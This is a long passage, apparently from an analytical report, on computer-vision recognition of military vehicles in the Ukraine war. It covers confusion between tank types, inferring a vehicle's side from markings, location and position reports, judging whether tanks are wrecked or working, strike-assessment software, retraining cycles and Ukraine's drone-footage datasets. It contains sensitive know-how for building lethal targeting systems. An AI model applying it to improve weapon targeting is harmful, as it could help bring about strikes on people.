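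The lists show no Ukrainian losses of T-72B3s because they count a vehicle that is captured and later lost only once, as a loss of its original operator. Ukraine captured at least 187 tanks of the T-72B3 series, and any that it put back into service and then lost are still counted as Russian losses. A developer who didn't know this rule might treat "T-72B3" as proof that a tank is Russian.

The lists don't show how many captured vehicles went back into service, and some entries read "captured and stripped". Boston 25 News reported in 2022 that Ukraine had captured 389 Russian tanks and 415 infantry fighting vehicles, and was already using many of both against Russia. By June 2026 the number of captured tanks had risen only to 538, while Russia's recorded tank losses had grown from 1,183 to 4,407. About a third of the tanks lost in the early months were captured, against fewer than 5% of those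 lost since. Most of the captured tanks were therefore taken in 2022, and some are presumably gone. They include modern types such as the T-80BVM, of which UNITED24 Media, citing Oryx, counted at least 35.

### Measured confusion between types

The clearest per-type figures come from radar. *Combining SAR Simulators to Train ATR Models with Synthetic Data* (2025) trained classifiers only on simulated radar images and tested them on ten types of vehicle. Overall accuracy was 87.9%, and accuracy on the D7 bulldozer, which resembles none of the others, was 99%. But the classifiers labeled 20.4% of the T-72 images as T-62s, an older Soviet tank. Overall accuracy doesn't reveal this problem because confusion between one pair of types has little effect on an average across ten.

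*Towards SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2024) reports much less confusion, with 97.75% overall accuracy and more than 95% on the T-72. Its classifier labeled 5.32% of ZSU-23-4 anti-aircraft vehicle images as BTR-70s and 1.1% of T-62 images as 2S1s. The paper suggests that the ZSU-23-4 and BTR-70 were confused because both have a round turret when seen from above, but it did not test this. It also reports that 7.35% of 2S1 images were labeled as BTR-70s, which can't be right if accuracy on the 2S1 was also above 95%.

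The difference between the two papers probably has more to do with training data than with the networks. An army rarely has radar images of its enemy's newest vehicles from every angle, and if it trains its networks on computer models instead, errors like the 20.4% become more likely. Text descriptions may not help much. *Towards a Large Language-Vision Question Answering Model for MSTAR Automatic Target Recognition* pairs radar images with captions, but apart from the name, it describes the T-62 and T-72 identically, as "a tracked medium main battle tank".

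Camera studies often avoid the problem by putting similar vehicles in one class. *Detection of military targets from images using deep learning models* (Borovyk, Barmak and Lytvynenko, 2025) describes a three-step method for drone images. The first network separates people from military equipment. The second sorts the equipment into tanks, infantry fighting vehicles and everything else, and the third picks out trucks and rocket launchers from the remainder. Borovyk and colleagues argue that a network with only two or three classes learns the differences better, because objects with common features are often misclassified.

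The second step, which tells tanks from infantry fighting vehicles, was the weakest. Its precision on test images was 88.6% and its recall 89.0%, though the abstract gives more than 91% for every step. Borovyk and colleagues average the three steps to get an overall score, but errors carry over from one step to the next. If the first step finds 90% of the tanks and the second labels 89% of those correctly, about 80% of all the tanks get the right label. Borovyk and colleagues name poor image resolution as a limit of the method.

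### The Kyiv-Mohyla study

In the Kyiv-Mohyla Academy course paper *Recognition of Military Equipment Using Computer Vision Methods*, Антощук (2025) set out to recognize military vehicles in footage from public road cameras, so that counts of passing equipment could confirm or refute other intelligence. The detector had 14 categories, including main battle tanks, helicopters and non-military vehicles. BMP-2s and BMP-3s shared a category for infantry fighting vehicles, and T-90s went into the tank category, because finer labels would have added too much noise.

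The two best models overall were a small YOLOv8 detector, which reached an mAP of 69.5 at an overlap threshold of 0.5, and a related model from the company Roboflow, which was trained on a dataset enlarged with altered copies and reached 72.4. Tanks, aircraft, helicopters, logistics vehicles and non-military vehicles were distinguished clearly, but the other categories, including infantry fighting vehicles, personnel carriers and self-propelled guns, were distinguished poorly.

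Similar appearance is only one possible reason the other categories didn't work. They also had fewer labeled examples. The five categories that worked had between 488 and 981 each, while none of the others had more than 307, and engineering vehicles had 44. The labels may have been inconsistent too. The paper's guide describes infantry fighting vehicles as "primarily wheeled", but the BMP-2 and BMP-3 run on tracks. A fair test of the effect of similar appearance would need equal numbers of pictures per category.

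Антощук started with 6,772 images, most of them copies or altered versions of one another. Антощук removed many with a script and by hand, relabeled the rest and added images from other collections, bringing the total to 3,299. The finished model still gave some objects, including a radar vehicle, a confidence of 1.0. Антощук traced these scores to duplicates that appeared in both the training and validation images. A network can recognize an image it has trained on almost from memory, so these scores don't show how confident it would be on a new one. The duplicates probably also raised the mAP figures, by an unknown amount.

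Антощук also suspected that squeezing every picture into a square made wrong answers more confident. Squeezing changes the proportions that help distinguish vehicles, so a tank that is 2.5 times as long as it is high in a widescreen frame becomes only 1.4 times as long. Training the small detector without squeezing raised its precision from 63.9% to 73.4% but lowered its recall from 69.0% to 62.2%, and mAP stayed about the same. The detector became more cautious but not clearly better.

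None of these studies tests whether a classifier can tell the T-64, T-72 and T-80 apart in drone images, which is the distinction that matters most in Ukraine. *Occlusion Robustness of CLIP for Military Vehicle Classification* uses an 18-class set of photographs that includes the T-62, T-72 and T-90 but not the T-64 or T-80. A closed-set classifier limited to those classes would mislabel every T-64 as another vehicle, and T-64s make up nearly half of Ukraine's recorded tank losses.

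### Why the right type doesn't give the side

A classifier trained to distinguish T-72s from other vehicles doesn't learn which side a T-72 belongs to. Even if it recognizes T-72s perfectly, the chance that a tank it labels a T-72 is hostile equals the share of T-72s in that area that are hostile. More training pictures of T-72s can't change this.

A vehicle's type is still some evidence of which side it belongs to. In the Oryx lists, 87% of the lost T-64s were Ukrainian and 83% of the lost T-72s were Russian. These shares depend on how each army uses its tanks and how often someone films the losses, so they are a poor estimate of each side's share of the tanks in any one sector. But they show why mixing up the two tanks is a serious error. If software labels a Ukrainian T-64 as a T-72, anyone who infers side from type will overestimate the chance that it is Russian.

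Recognizing a Western vehicle's type is usually enough to tell which side is using it, because few of these vehicles have changed hands. Of the 28 Leopard 2A4s on the Ukrainian list, Russia had captured two, and of the 25 M1A1 Abrams, one. The Conversation reported in 2023 that the US government had issued playing cards with pictures of 52 NATO-made weapons to help prevent friendly fire. Such cards can't show which side a T-72 belongs to, because both sides use that type.

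Janes (2022), writing four days after the full-scale invasion, noted that much of the equipment on both sides was of the same type or shared a design lineage. Aside from national modifications and markings, this equipment was hard to tell apart at the ranges of modern weapons. Most ground vehicles have no equivalent of the transponders that aircraft use to answer a coded radio query. Even the Oryx analysts leave out vehicles whose origin they can't establish.

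### Painted markings

Crews on both sides began spray-painting marks on their vehicles in the first days of the war, including the Russian "Z" and, later, Ukrainian crosses. Paint is cheap and people can read the marks at a glance, but they are often illegible in drone images. A letter 60 centimeters high is about nine pixels tall at 7 centimeters per pixel, and only three after the detector shrinks the frame, which is too few to show a "Z". Marks on the side of a hull are also hidden from above.

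Dirt can hide a marking on a friendly vehicle, and the enemy can imitate the marking. Suppose that 90% of friendly T-72s carry a white cross, that 5% of hostile T-72s also carry one (because they were captured, for example), and that 70% of the T-72s in the sector are hostile. The probability that a T-72 is hostile is then 11.5% if it has a cross and 95.7% if it does not.

If mud or wear hides half the crosses, a visible cross is as reliable a sign as before, but a missing one is less informative. Many friendly tanks now lack a visible cross, so the probability that a tank without one is hostile falls to 80.5%. Imitation makes a visible cross less reliable. If the enemy paints crosses on 30% of its T-72s, the probability that a tank with a cross is hostile is about 44%, so an operator learns very little from the mark meant to protect the crew.

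Captured tanks can also keep their old marks at first. UNITED24 Media's *Russia Has Lost Over 4,000 Tanks in Ukraine* includes a February 2023 photograph of a captured Russian tank, still marked "Z", awaiting repair at a Ukrainian brigade's workshop. Software that had learned to associate "Z" with Russian vehicles would label that tank Russian until someone painted over the letter. Cages also stop distinguishing the two sides once both armies weld them on.

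### Location, direction and shared positions

The best evidence of which side a vehicle belongs to usually comes from outside the image, such as from its location. Suppose 70% of the T-72s in a sector are hostile. An operator who treats every T-72 there as hostile is wrong 30% of the time. Now suppose a T-72 appears at a place where any given hostile T-72 is 20 times as likely to be as any given one of the operator's own. The odds that it is hostile rise from 70 to 30, or 2.33, to 46.7, which is a probability of 97.9%.

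If the front line moves and the same place becomes contested, the location may favor "hostile" by only 2 to 1. The odds that the vehicle is hostile are then 4.67 to 1, a probability of 82.4%.

| What the operator knows | Strength of the location evidence | Probability that the T-72 is hostile | Confidence score for "T-72" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type only | None | 70% | 99% |
| Type, and a place well behind a stable hostile line | 20 to 1 | 97.9% | 99% |
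| Type, and the same place after the line has moved | 2 to 1 | 82.4% | 99% |

The score in the last column is the same in all three cases because the image is the same. A rejection threshold on that score therefore accepts all three, whether the score is based on softmax, energy or distance to the training data. The danger comes when a system keeps using the old map. It reports 97.9% when the correct figure is 82.4%, so the real error rate is about eight times what the operator expects. In a fast advance, an army's map is likely to be out of date in the places where its vehicles are mixing with the enemy's.

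Direction of travel gives a little more evidence of which side a tank belongs to. A tank driving toward one's own positions from the enemy's side is more likely to be attacking, but it could also be a friendly tank returning from a raid or towing a damaged one home. A drone needs several frames to establish the direction, since a turret can point backward. Odds of 20 to 1 for location and 5 to 1 for direction multiply to 100 to 1 only if direction is just as informative once the location is known. Direction adds little behind a stable hostile line, where nearly every tank is hostile whichever way it drives.

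In shared-position systems, an army's own vehicles report where they are, and software checks whether any of them is where the drone has found a tank. A match is strong evidence that the tank is friendly. A missing match is stronger evidence that it is hostile the more reliably the army's vehicles report. If 95% of the army's T-72s report, a match will be missing for 5% of them and for all hostile ones. A missing match is then 20 times as likely for a hostile T-72 as for a friendly one, and in the invented sector the probability that the tank is hostile is again 97.9%. If jamming or dead batteries reduce reporting to 50%, a missing match is only twice as likely for a hostile tank, and the probability falls to 82.4%.

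Old position reports cause errors even when every vehicle sends them. A tank driving at 30 kilometers per hour moves 5 kilometers in ten minutes, so a system relying on a ten-minute-old report would find no match near the drone's target. The reports also have to reach the drone or its operator. A munition that flies without a link can carry only the positions it had at launch. It could be programmed not to attack near those positions, but this protects only vehicles that have not moved.

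### Documented mistakes about side

In August 2023, Russian sources shared footage of a Lancet, a Russian attack drone, and said it had hit an M-55S, a Slovenian-modernized tank in Ukrainian service. Defence Blog, citing the account Clash Report, reported that the target was an abandoned Russian T-90M, so the original claim had both the type and the side wrong. It is unclear whether the operator made the same mistake, because the blog also suggested that the Russian army may have destroyed its own tank on purpose to keep it out of Ukrainian hands. Defence Blog did not attribute the choice of target to software.

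Other reports concern related errors, including mistakes about the kind of vehicle. In June 2023, Fortune carried an Associated Press report on a video that Russia presented as a strike on Leopard tanks. Two experts in military vehicles thought the helicopter's missile had not hit a tank, and one said the target was probably heavy farm equipment. In December 2022, the Russian state agency TASS claimed that Ukrainian units had shelled each other's positions near Kreminna, and The Conversation repeated the claim in an article describing friendly fire as a problem for both armies. The claim is weak evidence because it comes from one army's state media and concerns the other's mistakes. Shelling a position also needn't involve recognizing a vehicle. *Preliminary Lessons in Conventional Warfighting*, a 2022 RUSI report by Zabrodskyi et al., has a section headed "Russian Forces Are Prone to Fratricide".

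There appears to be no publicly known case of recognition software mistaking one army's vehicle for the other's. This is weak evidence of how often it happens, because an army has good reasons not to publish video of a drone hitting its own tank, and outsiders who see such a video usually can't tell whether a person or a program picked the target. The army itself could find out by comparing the place and time of each strike with its vehicles' position reports.

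## Telling destroyed, damaged and abandoned vehicles from working ones

Even if an operator is sure that a T-72 is hostile, it may have burned out weeks ago and not be worth a drone. Vehicles that stop near the front often stay there because a recovery crew would also come under drone attack. Reconnaissance drones therefore film wrecks and working vehicles along the same roads, and software that identifies only a vehicle's type gives wrecked and working tanks the same label.

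### The four states

Volunteers who track losses sort vehicles into four states. Roughly, a destroyed vehicle has burned or broken up beyond repair, and a damaged one has visible harm that a workshop might fix. An abandoned vehicle has no crew, whatever its condition, and a captured one is in enemy hands. The table gives the Russian losses that Janovsky and colleagues had recorded on the Oryx site by mid-2026.

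| State | All equipment | Share | Tanks | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Destroyed | 18,686 | 79% | 3,310 | 75% |
| Damaged | 988 | 4% | 164 | 4% |
| Abandoned | 1,199 | 5% | 395 | 9% |
| Captured | 2,830 | 12% | 538 | 12% |

The shares on the Ukrainian list from Janovsky and colleagues are similar, with 78% destroyed and about 6% each damaged and abandoned.

"Destroyed" and "damaged" describe a vehicle's condition, while "abandoned" and "captured" describe who has it. Many entries have both kinds of label, but Oryx counts each vehicle only once. Of 365 lost T-72Bs, it counts only eight as damaged, although another 11 are listed as "damaged and abandoned" and six as "damaged and captured". Oryx also counts some vehicles marked "captured and stripped" as destroyed, although a tank without its radios and sights may look intact from the air.

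The labels also change over time. Oryx warns that many abandoned vehicles will end up captured or destroyed, and some entries are already labeled "captured and later destroyed". Oryx (2022) counted 3,050 captured items when its list of Russian losses had 21,648 items. The list has since grown by about 2,000 items, but the captured count has fallen by 220. The captured count in the Ukrainian list by Janovsky and colleagues has also fallen, from 1,401 in an earlier copy to 1,191 now. These counts can fall only if the editors relabel or remove entries, so developers who downloaded the lists a year apart would have different labels for some of the same vehicles.

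According to The Insider's *OSINT project Oryx puts Russia's confirmed losses in Ukraine at 4,390 tanks*, Oryx's list of Russian losses reached the maximum size for a post on its blogging platform, so the editors made room by trimming the data in the links to photographs. Janovsky said this could make it harder for researchers to verify old entries. The volunteers behind a second database, WarSpotting, say their data can't be trusted because photographs can be forged or misattributed, but that it may still be closer to reality than any official claim.

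### What a drone can see

Some signs of damage are visible in a single frame, but others need a thermal camera or a second look. The table is inferred from how the vehicles work and isn't based on a test.

| Cue | What it suggests | What the drone needs | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing turret | Destroyed | One frame | A shed or net can hide the turret |
| Burned paint and rust | Destroyed | One color frame, fairly close | A working tank can have scorched armor |
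| Open hatches | Crew has left | One sharp frame from above | Crews also open hatches to rest or to see out |
| Thrown track | Can't drive | One sharp frame | The gun may still work |
| Warm engine | Ran recently | Thermal camera | Fire and sunlight also heat a hull |
| Movement | Working | Seconds of video | Another vehicle may be towing it |
| Fresh tracks on the ground | Arrived recently | One frame on soft ground, or two images | It may have broken down on arrival |
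| Same place in two images | Not working | Two passes, hours or days apart | Crews leave dug-in tanks in place for days |

A missing turret is the clearest sign in a single frame that a tank has been destroyed. The T-64, T-72 and T-80 store ammunition in a ring below the turret, and if a hit sets it off, the explosion can throw the turret many meters. But many destroyed tanks keep their turrets, and smaller cues, such as hatches, disappear with distance. If one pixel covers 7 centimeters, a 50-centimeter hatch is about seven pixels wide, and only two or three after a detector shrinks the frame to a third of its width.

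Engine heat can help identify a working vehicle for a few hours after it is switched off. If an engine deck starts 40 °C warmer than its surroundings and the difference falls to 40 · exp(−*t*/2) °C after *t* hours, the deck will be about 15 °C warmer after two hours and 2 °C warmer after six. A tank parked since midnight and a wreck that burned last week could therefore look equally cold at dawn. A burning tank is far hotter than any engine, so a system that treats heat as a sign of a working vehicle would rank it as the most likely to work.

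Movement is the best evidence that a vehicle works, but most working tanks are standing still when a drone passes, because both armies hide their tanks and move them as seldom as they can. Comparing two images taken days apart helps more, especially if an army keeps a map of known wrecks and checks each new detection against it. Such a map goes out of date when a crew recovers a vehicle, and a working tank parked next to a wreck can be mistaken for it.

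### Identical pictures with different answers

A freshly abandoned tank can look exactly like a working one. Crews leave tanks that have run out of fuel, sunk into mud or broken down, and these problems may not be visible from above. A shaped-charge warhead, the kind most attack drones carry against armor, can kill a crew or wreck the electronics through a hole a few centimeters wide, which is smaller than one pixel in an image at 7 centimeters per pixel.

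Better software can't tell an abandoned tank from a crewed one if the image shows no difference between them. Suppose 100 undamaged-looking tanks are standing still in a sector, and the crews of 30 have left. If the two groups look the same, the most accurate strategy is to label all 100 as crewed, which is right 70% of the time. Doing better would require thermal data, repeated observation or a report from someone who saw the crews leave.

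Working tanks can also look like wrecks. Reactive armor that has exploded leaves blackened, empty brackets, and a cage hit by several drones hangs in pieces. Trench Art's *70 Drone Strikes to Kill 1 'Difficult' Porcupine Tank* describes a Russian tank near Toretsk in eastern Ukraine that survived around 70 drone strikes while trying to cross no-man's-land. The tank must have looked badly damaged while it was still dangerous.

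### Classifiers trained on loss photographs

Loss lists seem useful as training data because their photographs come with labels. *Russian Tank Destroyed or Not Classifier*, a hobby project on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, used pictures of Russian tanks from Oryx. Removing photographs with several vehicles or no label left 487 destroyed tanks and 228 that were not destroyed. The developer trained two networks on 85% of the pictures and validated them on the rest. A small network built from scratch reached 73% accuracy, and a pretrained ResNet-18 reached 90%.

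Always answering "destroyed" would have been right about 68% of the time, so the small network may have learned almost nothing. The validation set had only about 107 pictures, which gives a 95% confidence interval for accuracy of roughly 65% to 81% for that network and 84% to 96% for ResNet-18. The developer doesn't report accuracy for each class. ResNet-18 made about 11 errors, and if all of them were on the 34 or so tanks that weren't destroyed, it mislabeled about a third of them as destroyed.

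The larger problem is that the "not destroyed" class has no tanks that were still fighting. Its pictures are labeled "captured" or "abandoned", so the test measures how well a network separates burned tanks from tanks that someone left or seized. A drone has to separate both from tanks with crews inside. The labeling rule adds errors too, because any picture with "destroyed" among its labels counts as destroyed, even one that shows an intact tank which burned only after its capture. The developer also notes that the model can't tell whether a picture contains a tank at all.

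The way people photograph vehicle losses biases the models trained on those photographs. Most of the pictures are close-ups taken after the loss, by someone standing beside the vehicle or by a drone hovering low over it. Pictures of captured tanks often include a flag, a tow cable or soldiers posing on the tank, and a network can learn to recognize those instead of the tank's condition. Damaged vehicles are rare in loss lists partly because crews drive or tow them away before anyone photographs them.

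A network could also use a tank's version as a shortcut for judging its condition. Of 32 lost T-72BAs, 16 were captured, compared with only one of 206 lost T-72Bs of the 2022 pattern. Most captures of Russian tanks happened early in the war, so a network could learn that a T-72BA is probably intact. In the Oryx totals given by Ukrinform's *Russia lost more than 5,000 pieces of equipment in war against Ukraine* in August 2022, 36% of the items were not destroyed. By mid-2026 the share was 21%. Tank captures have almost stopped. *Russia lost over 20,000 units of military equipment since Feb. 24, 2022* (Goncharova, 2025) gave the number of captured tanks as 534, and only four more have been added to the list since. A classifier that learned the proportions of 2022 would call too many of today's losses intact.

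Strike videos would make better training data than loss lists. Ukrainian units submit them to the government under a scheme called ePoints and earn points for each vehicle or weapon they destroy, which they exchange for more drones, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. BBC's *Kill Russian soldiers, win points* describes thousands of images arriving every day. A strike video often shows the vehicle before the hit, from a drone's angle, so it could supply the pictures of working vehicles that loss lists lack. Footage from a second drone may show the result. The selection would still be uneven, since pilots film the vehicles they found and chose to attack.

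### Automated damage assessment

Armies call judging the results of a strike battle damage assessment. Most published work on automating it concerns buildings. The review *Advances and Challenges in Intelligent Damage Assessment of Objects* lists six public datasets of satellite or drone images, the largest with 22,068 images, and all of them grade damage to buildings. One of them, RescueNet, contains drone images taken after a hurricane and sorts buildings into four levels of damage, but it has a single class for vehicles and doesn't record their condition. The review also finds that the field has no common standard for levels of damage. DSIAC, a US defense information center, compiled *Machine-Learning to Detect Battle Damage Using Satellite Images* from existing research. The main wartime example in that report is also a method for finding destroyed buildings, in Syria.

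Results on buildings are moderate even though buildings are large and don't move. *Building Damage Assessment in Conflict Zones* (2024) tested four networks designed for natural disasters on satellite images of Mariupol, with and without further training. The best F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 69% for two levels of damage and 59% for three. Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on each class, was higher, at 86% and 79%. The gap probably arises because most buildings were intact, so even a small error rate on them produces many false alarms. These lower the F1 score but barely affect balanced accuracy.

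These methods work poorly on vehicles. Many compare an image from before the strike with one from after. This works for buildings, which stay in place, but the earlier image of a tank's position usually shows an empty field. Satellite pixels are also too coarse. At 50 centimeters per pixel, the hull of a T-72 covers about 14 by 7 pixels, enough to show that something is there but not whether its hatches are open.

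The most direct work on vehicles comes from China. Xu, Yu and colleagues (2022), in *Ground Target Detection and Damage Assessment by Patrol Missiles Based on YOLO-VGGNet*, designed software for loitering munitions, which circle over an area before attacking. It needs no earlier image and runs in three steps:

1. A YOLO detector finds the target and names it as a tank, radar, supply vehicle or tent.
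2. A separate network for that type grades it as normal, slightly damaged, functionally damaged (at least one key part lost) or severely damaged (all key parts lost).
3. If the grade is "functionally damaged", a third network checks individual parts, such as a tank's turret. Training it took only undamaged examples. Certain filters inside the network respond strongly to each part, and if their response falls below a threshold, the software reports that part as destroyed.

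The system graded damage 16.0% more accurately than a method that compares before-and-after images, and 8.8% more accurately than an earlier pair of networks. Its check on individual parts was right 72% of the time. All the images came from a simulator built with the Unity game engine, and the test set for grading damage had 50 images per type of target. Simulated wrecks look the way their designers imagined them, so these figures could be very different for real tanks. Detection errors can also affect the damage grade, because a tank that the detector mislabels as a supply vehicle goes to the network trained on damaged trucks.

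The check on parts treats a weak response to the turret as a sign that the turret is gone. A cage or net also weakens that response, so in Ukraine the software could report a working turtle tank as one that has lost its turret. Xu and colleagues didn't test covered vehicles.

A follow-up, *Ground Target Recognition and Damage Assessment of Patrol Missiles* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2024), added infrared images, and the gains over the same two kinds of method rose to 19% and 10.3%. This was also in simulation, where the heat of a struck vehicle depends on the simulator's assumptions. *Damage Assessment of Tank Based on Neural Radiance Fields and Hierarchical Analysis* (Zhang, Lou and colleagues, 2025) builds a 3D model of the tank from photographs, matches the damaged areas to its parts, and assesses movement (hull and tracks) separately from firepower (barrel and turret). This separation is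 useful because a tank with a thrown track may still shoot. But a 3D model needs pictures from several sides, so a drone would have to fly around the tank. The improvements it reports are in outlining the parts and rebuilding the shape.

No published accuracy figure seems to exist for software that judges, from real drone footage, whether a military vehicle still works.

### Why a high score doesn't mean a working tank

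The confidence scores and open-set methods described earlier can't show whether a tank still works, because a high score for the label "T-72" is correct even when the T-72 is burned out.

Some wrecks probably score lower than working tanks because rust and missing parts make them look less like the tanks in the training pictures. But a threshold strict enough to reject those wrecks could also reject working tanks under cages or nets.

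The scores may be even more misleading if the training pictures came from loss lists, which are among the largest public collections of photographs of Russian tanks. A network trained mostly on burned tanks could give a wreck a higher "tank" score than an undamaged tank with its crew aboard.

The software therefore needs a separate output for condition. If a softmax classifier instead had classes such as "working tank" and "destroyed tank", they would split the score for "tank", as look-alike types do, and both might fall below the threshold. With separate outputs for type and condition, the software can report a tank of unknown condition and leave the decision to the operator.

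Even software that is good at judging a tank's condition can leave many wrecks among the targets. Suppose 100 tanks are in view, 80 of them wrecks, and the software judges both wrecks and working tanks correctly 90% of the time. It labels 18 of the 20 working tanks as working, along with 8 of the wrecks, so about 31% of the tanks labeled working are wrecks. If drones attacked any tank, 80% of their targets would be wrecks. Drones that attacked only moving tanks would hit almost no wrecks, but if a quarter of the working tanks were moving, they would find only five of the 20.

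TWZ has described a future scenario in which drones patrol assigned areas, choose moving vehicles as targets to be sure they are active, and avoid hitting the same target twice. It didn't say that any drone now in use can do this.

### Repeat strikes in Ukraine

Reports of many drones hitting one vehicle are common, and most concern vehicles that still worked or could be recovered. UNITED24 Media quotes Ukrainian company commander Viacheslav Khodak as saying that one of his unit's Leopard tanks withstood 52 hits from Molniya and FPV drones in February. The crew had taken shelter nearby. One Russian drone attacked while another adjusted the strikes and a third waited for the crew to come out. When the strikes stopped, the crew ran back, started the engine and drove the tank away in daylight. Khodak said a platoon commander had already recovered tanks this way twice.

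For most of that day the tank was empty and motionless, so the label "abandoned" would have fitted a single frame. The Russian pilots were right to keep treating it as a target. Why they stopped is unknown. They may have mistaken the working tank for a wreck, or they may have run out of drones. The account comes from one officer on the side that kept the tank.

Some repeat strikes are planned. Forces News' *Ukrainian drones use double-tap attack to defeat Russian tanks* describes footage in which one drone broke through the cage of a T-64BV and another flew in through the gap. Software that blocked strikes on any vehicle already hit would prevent this tactic.

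The low cost of drones also favors another strike when a vehicle's condition is in doubt. An FPV drone costs a few hundred dollars, according to Forces News. At $500 each, 52 drones cost $26,000, far less than a tank that might return to the front. Hitting a wreck again wastes little money, but it may use up the unit's last drone of the day, leaving none for a working tank. ePoints may add to the incentive, since a unit that burns an abandoned tank has a clearer claim to having destroyed it than one that leaves it alone.

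Public reporting contains no count of the drones either army has used on vehicles that no longer worked, and no documented case of software choosing a wreck. Ukraine's government could probably produce a count from the videos it collects. It would have to match each strike by place and date to earlier strikes, then have people judge whether the vehicle still worked in the first frames. The reviewers would be unable to tell in some cases, and the share of those cases would show roughly how often a drone's camera image is not enough to judge by.

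## Teaching a system a new appearance

When a recognition system fails because of a cage, a paint pattern or a new type of vehicle, its developers usually retrain it on pictures of the modified or new vehicles. Retraining helps more the sooner the retrained system reaches the drones, because the vehicles keep changing in the meantime.

### The update loop

An update takes six steps.

1. Someone notices a failure. A wrong label on a screen is easy to spot, but a missed vehicle leaves nothing to see, so a person has to watch the video and compare it with the software's output. TNO's method for grouping errors automatically helps only after people have supplied the right answers.
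2. Soldiers or analysts collect pictures of the new appearance. They need many different vehicles, since fifty frames from one video show the same truck in the same light.
3. Labelers draw boxes and enter the names. At 30 seconds per box, 2,000 boxes take about 17 hours.
4. Developers continue training the existing network, usually on a mix of new and old pictures.
5. They test the result on vehicles that they kept out of training.
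6. They send the new version to the devices. Software that scans video on a server needs one installation, while drones already packed in boxes near the front may each need their own.

Suppose an army repaints its trucks every 30 days. After noticing a new pattern, the other side needs 10 days to collect pictures, 3 to label them, 2 to train the model, 3 to test it and 5 to distribute the update, a total of 23 days. If it notices the change immediately, the updated model is current for 7 days before the next repainting. If noticing takes 5 days, the model is current for only 2. If the whole process takes more than 30 days, each update arrives after the army has replaced the pattern the model was trained on.

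Saving a day at any step adds a day of use. In this example, faster computers can save at most 2 days, while collection and distribution together take 15, so an army would gain more from better access to footage and a quicker way to load files onto drones.

However, an army cannot repaint all its trucks at once, so old and new patterns are both in use for weeks. An outdated model is therefore more useful than the example suggests, and the updated model still has to recognize the old patterns.

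### How an update can damage old skills

If a network is retrained only on pictures of caged tanks, its accuracy on plain ones can collapse. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. It happens because all the classes share most of the network's weights, the internal numbers that training adjusts, and nothing in the new training penalizes the network for getting worse at plain tanks. The usual remedy is to keep the earlier pictures in the training set. Developers can also freeze the early layers, which respond to edges and textures, and adjust only the later ones.

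To test for forgetting, developers keep a separate test set for each earlier appearance and run both the old and new versions of the system on all of them. The accuracies below are invented.

| Test set | Share of tanks in the field | Old version | Retrained on caged tanks only | Retrained on a mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain tanks | 80% | 90% | 70% | 89% |
| Caged tanks | 20% | 55% | 85% | 80% |
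| All tanks, weighted by share | 100% | 83% | 73% | 87% |

A developer who averaged the scores on the two test sets would see the average rise from 72.5% to 77.5% with the version trained only on caged tanks, but that version would do 10 points worse in the field than the one it replaced.

Retraining shifts the confidence scores, so the old rejection threshold may accept a different share of vehicles. Besides rechecking accuracy, the test should therefore include unknown vehicles, both with and without cages.

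*Zero-Shot Scene Understanding for Automatic Target Recognition Using Large Vision-Language Models* (Ranasinghe, VS and colleagues, 2025) mentions learning without forgetting as a goal for military systems but doesn't measure it. There appears to be no public measurement of how much systems forget as vehicles change appearance during a war. The nearest evidence is encouraging. In TNO's camouflage experiment, detectors still scored about as well on uncovered vehicles when a quarter of their training pictures had been edited to show covers.

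### Ukraine's supply of footage

Ukraine's Defense Ministry has often cited a figure of more than 50,000 video streams a month. The figure dates from a 2025 summit in Lviv, where Yurii Myronenko, then a deputy minister, used it for fixed-wing drones along the front, according to the ministry's *Over 50,000 video streams monthly*. He said that the training data grew by thousands of videos a day and that a dedicated team of specialists annotated them. UNITED24 Media's *What Can Ukraine’s Battlefield AI Do?* repeated the figure in October 2026 but applied it to all unmanned systems along the front.

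By August 2026, the ministry's detection software, which runs inside the battlefield management system DELTA, was processing over 100,000 drone video streams a month, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ukrainian defense companies to train their own AI models*. The two figures don't show that the supply doubled, because the older one counts what one kind of drone produces and the newer one counts what the software processes.

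Developers train on a much smaller, labeled part of this material. Avengers Labs, the ministry's training platform, holds 5 million annotated frames, most of them from DELTA. That equals only 46 hours of continuous video at 30 frames per second, but the frames are far more useful than 46 hours from one drone because they come from many flights. Euromaidan Press' *9,000 drones, terabytes a day* quotes Mykhailo Fedorov, then defense minister, on "millions of annotated frames" from tens of thousands of combat flights. If 5 million frames came from 50,000 flights, each flight would have supplied about 100 on average.

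The Brave1 Dataroom is a separate platform that the US software company Palantir helped to create. In January, *Ukraine feeds sensitive military data to Palantir AI for training* (Gosselin-Malo, 2026) described it as a secure environment where Ukrainian companies can train and check their algorithms. The Dataroom has probably done little to help recognize ground vehicles so far, because the datasets described in the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Over 100 Ukrainian companies are already leveraging Brave1 Dataroom* are visual and thermal images of aerial targets, especially Shaheds, the long-range attack drones that Russia launches at Ukraine.

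That may change, because the ministry plans to merge the two platforms. Компьютерное Обозрение's *Платформи Brave1 Dataroom та Avengers Labs об'єднають для створення AI-моделей* reported the plan on November 27, 2026. By then more than 130 companies in the Dataroom had developed over 1,000 models for intercepting aerial targets. The merged platform would still focus mainly on aerial targets, but its users should also get easier access to the frames of tanks and artillery.

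Ukraine has opened the data to allies in stages. It announced a partnership with Germany in April 2026, and on August 24 it signed an agreement that made Britain the first foreign country with access to Avengers Labs (Antoniuk, 2026, *Ukraine to give Britain access to battlefield data to train AI*). Denmark followed in November with a letter of intent (Singsit, 2026, *Ukraine, Denmark agree on defence AI cooperation, Avengers Labs access*).

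Myronenko told UNITED24 Media in *How Ukraine's Exclusive War Data Trains AI* that developers submit their training code to the platform and can't copy the data. This protects the footage, but it also prevents outside researchers from publishing a test set that others could check. That probably helps explain why so many public studies still use American images of parked vehicles.

The first British projects, which have little to do with recognizing tanks, include one that turns fiber-optic cables into sensors and another that develops low-power AI chips, according to Janes. *Ukraine's deadly AI training platform for drone tech opens to UK companies* (Livingstone, 2026) reports that in September the British defense ministry invited up to a dozen companies to propose further uses, emphasizing technology that works without communications or satellite navigation.

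A private collection has more hours of footage. Enabled Intelligence, a Virginia company that prepares data for the US military, added more than 500,000 hours of drone video from Ukraine to its library in June 2026. UNITED24 Media's *500,000 Hours of Ukraine Combat Footage Are Now Training the Next Generation* reports that the video covers vehicle classification and ground activity in varied weather and terrain, and that approved users in the US, Ukraine and NATO countries can access it.

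### Labels, age and modified vehicles

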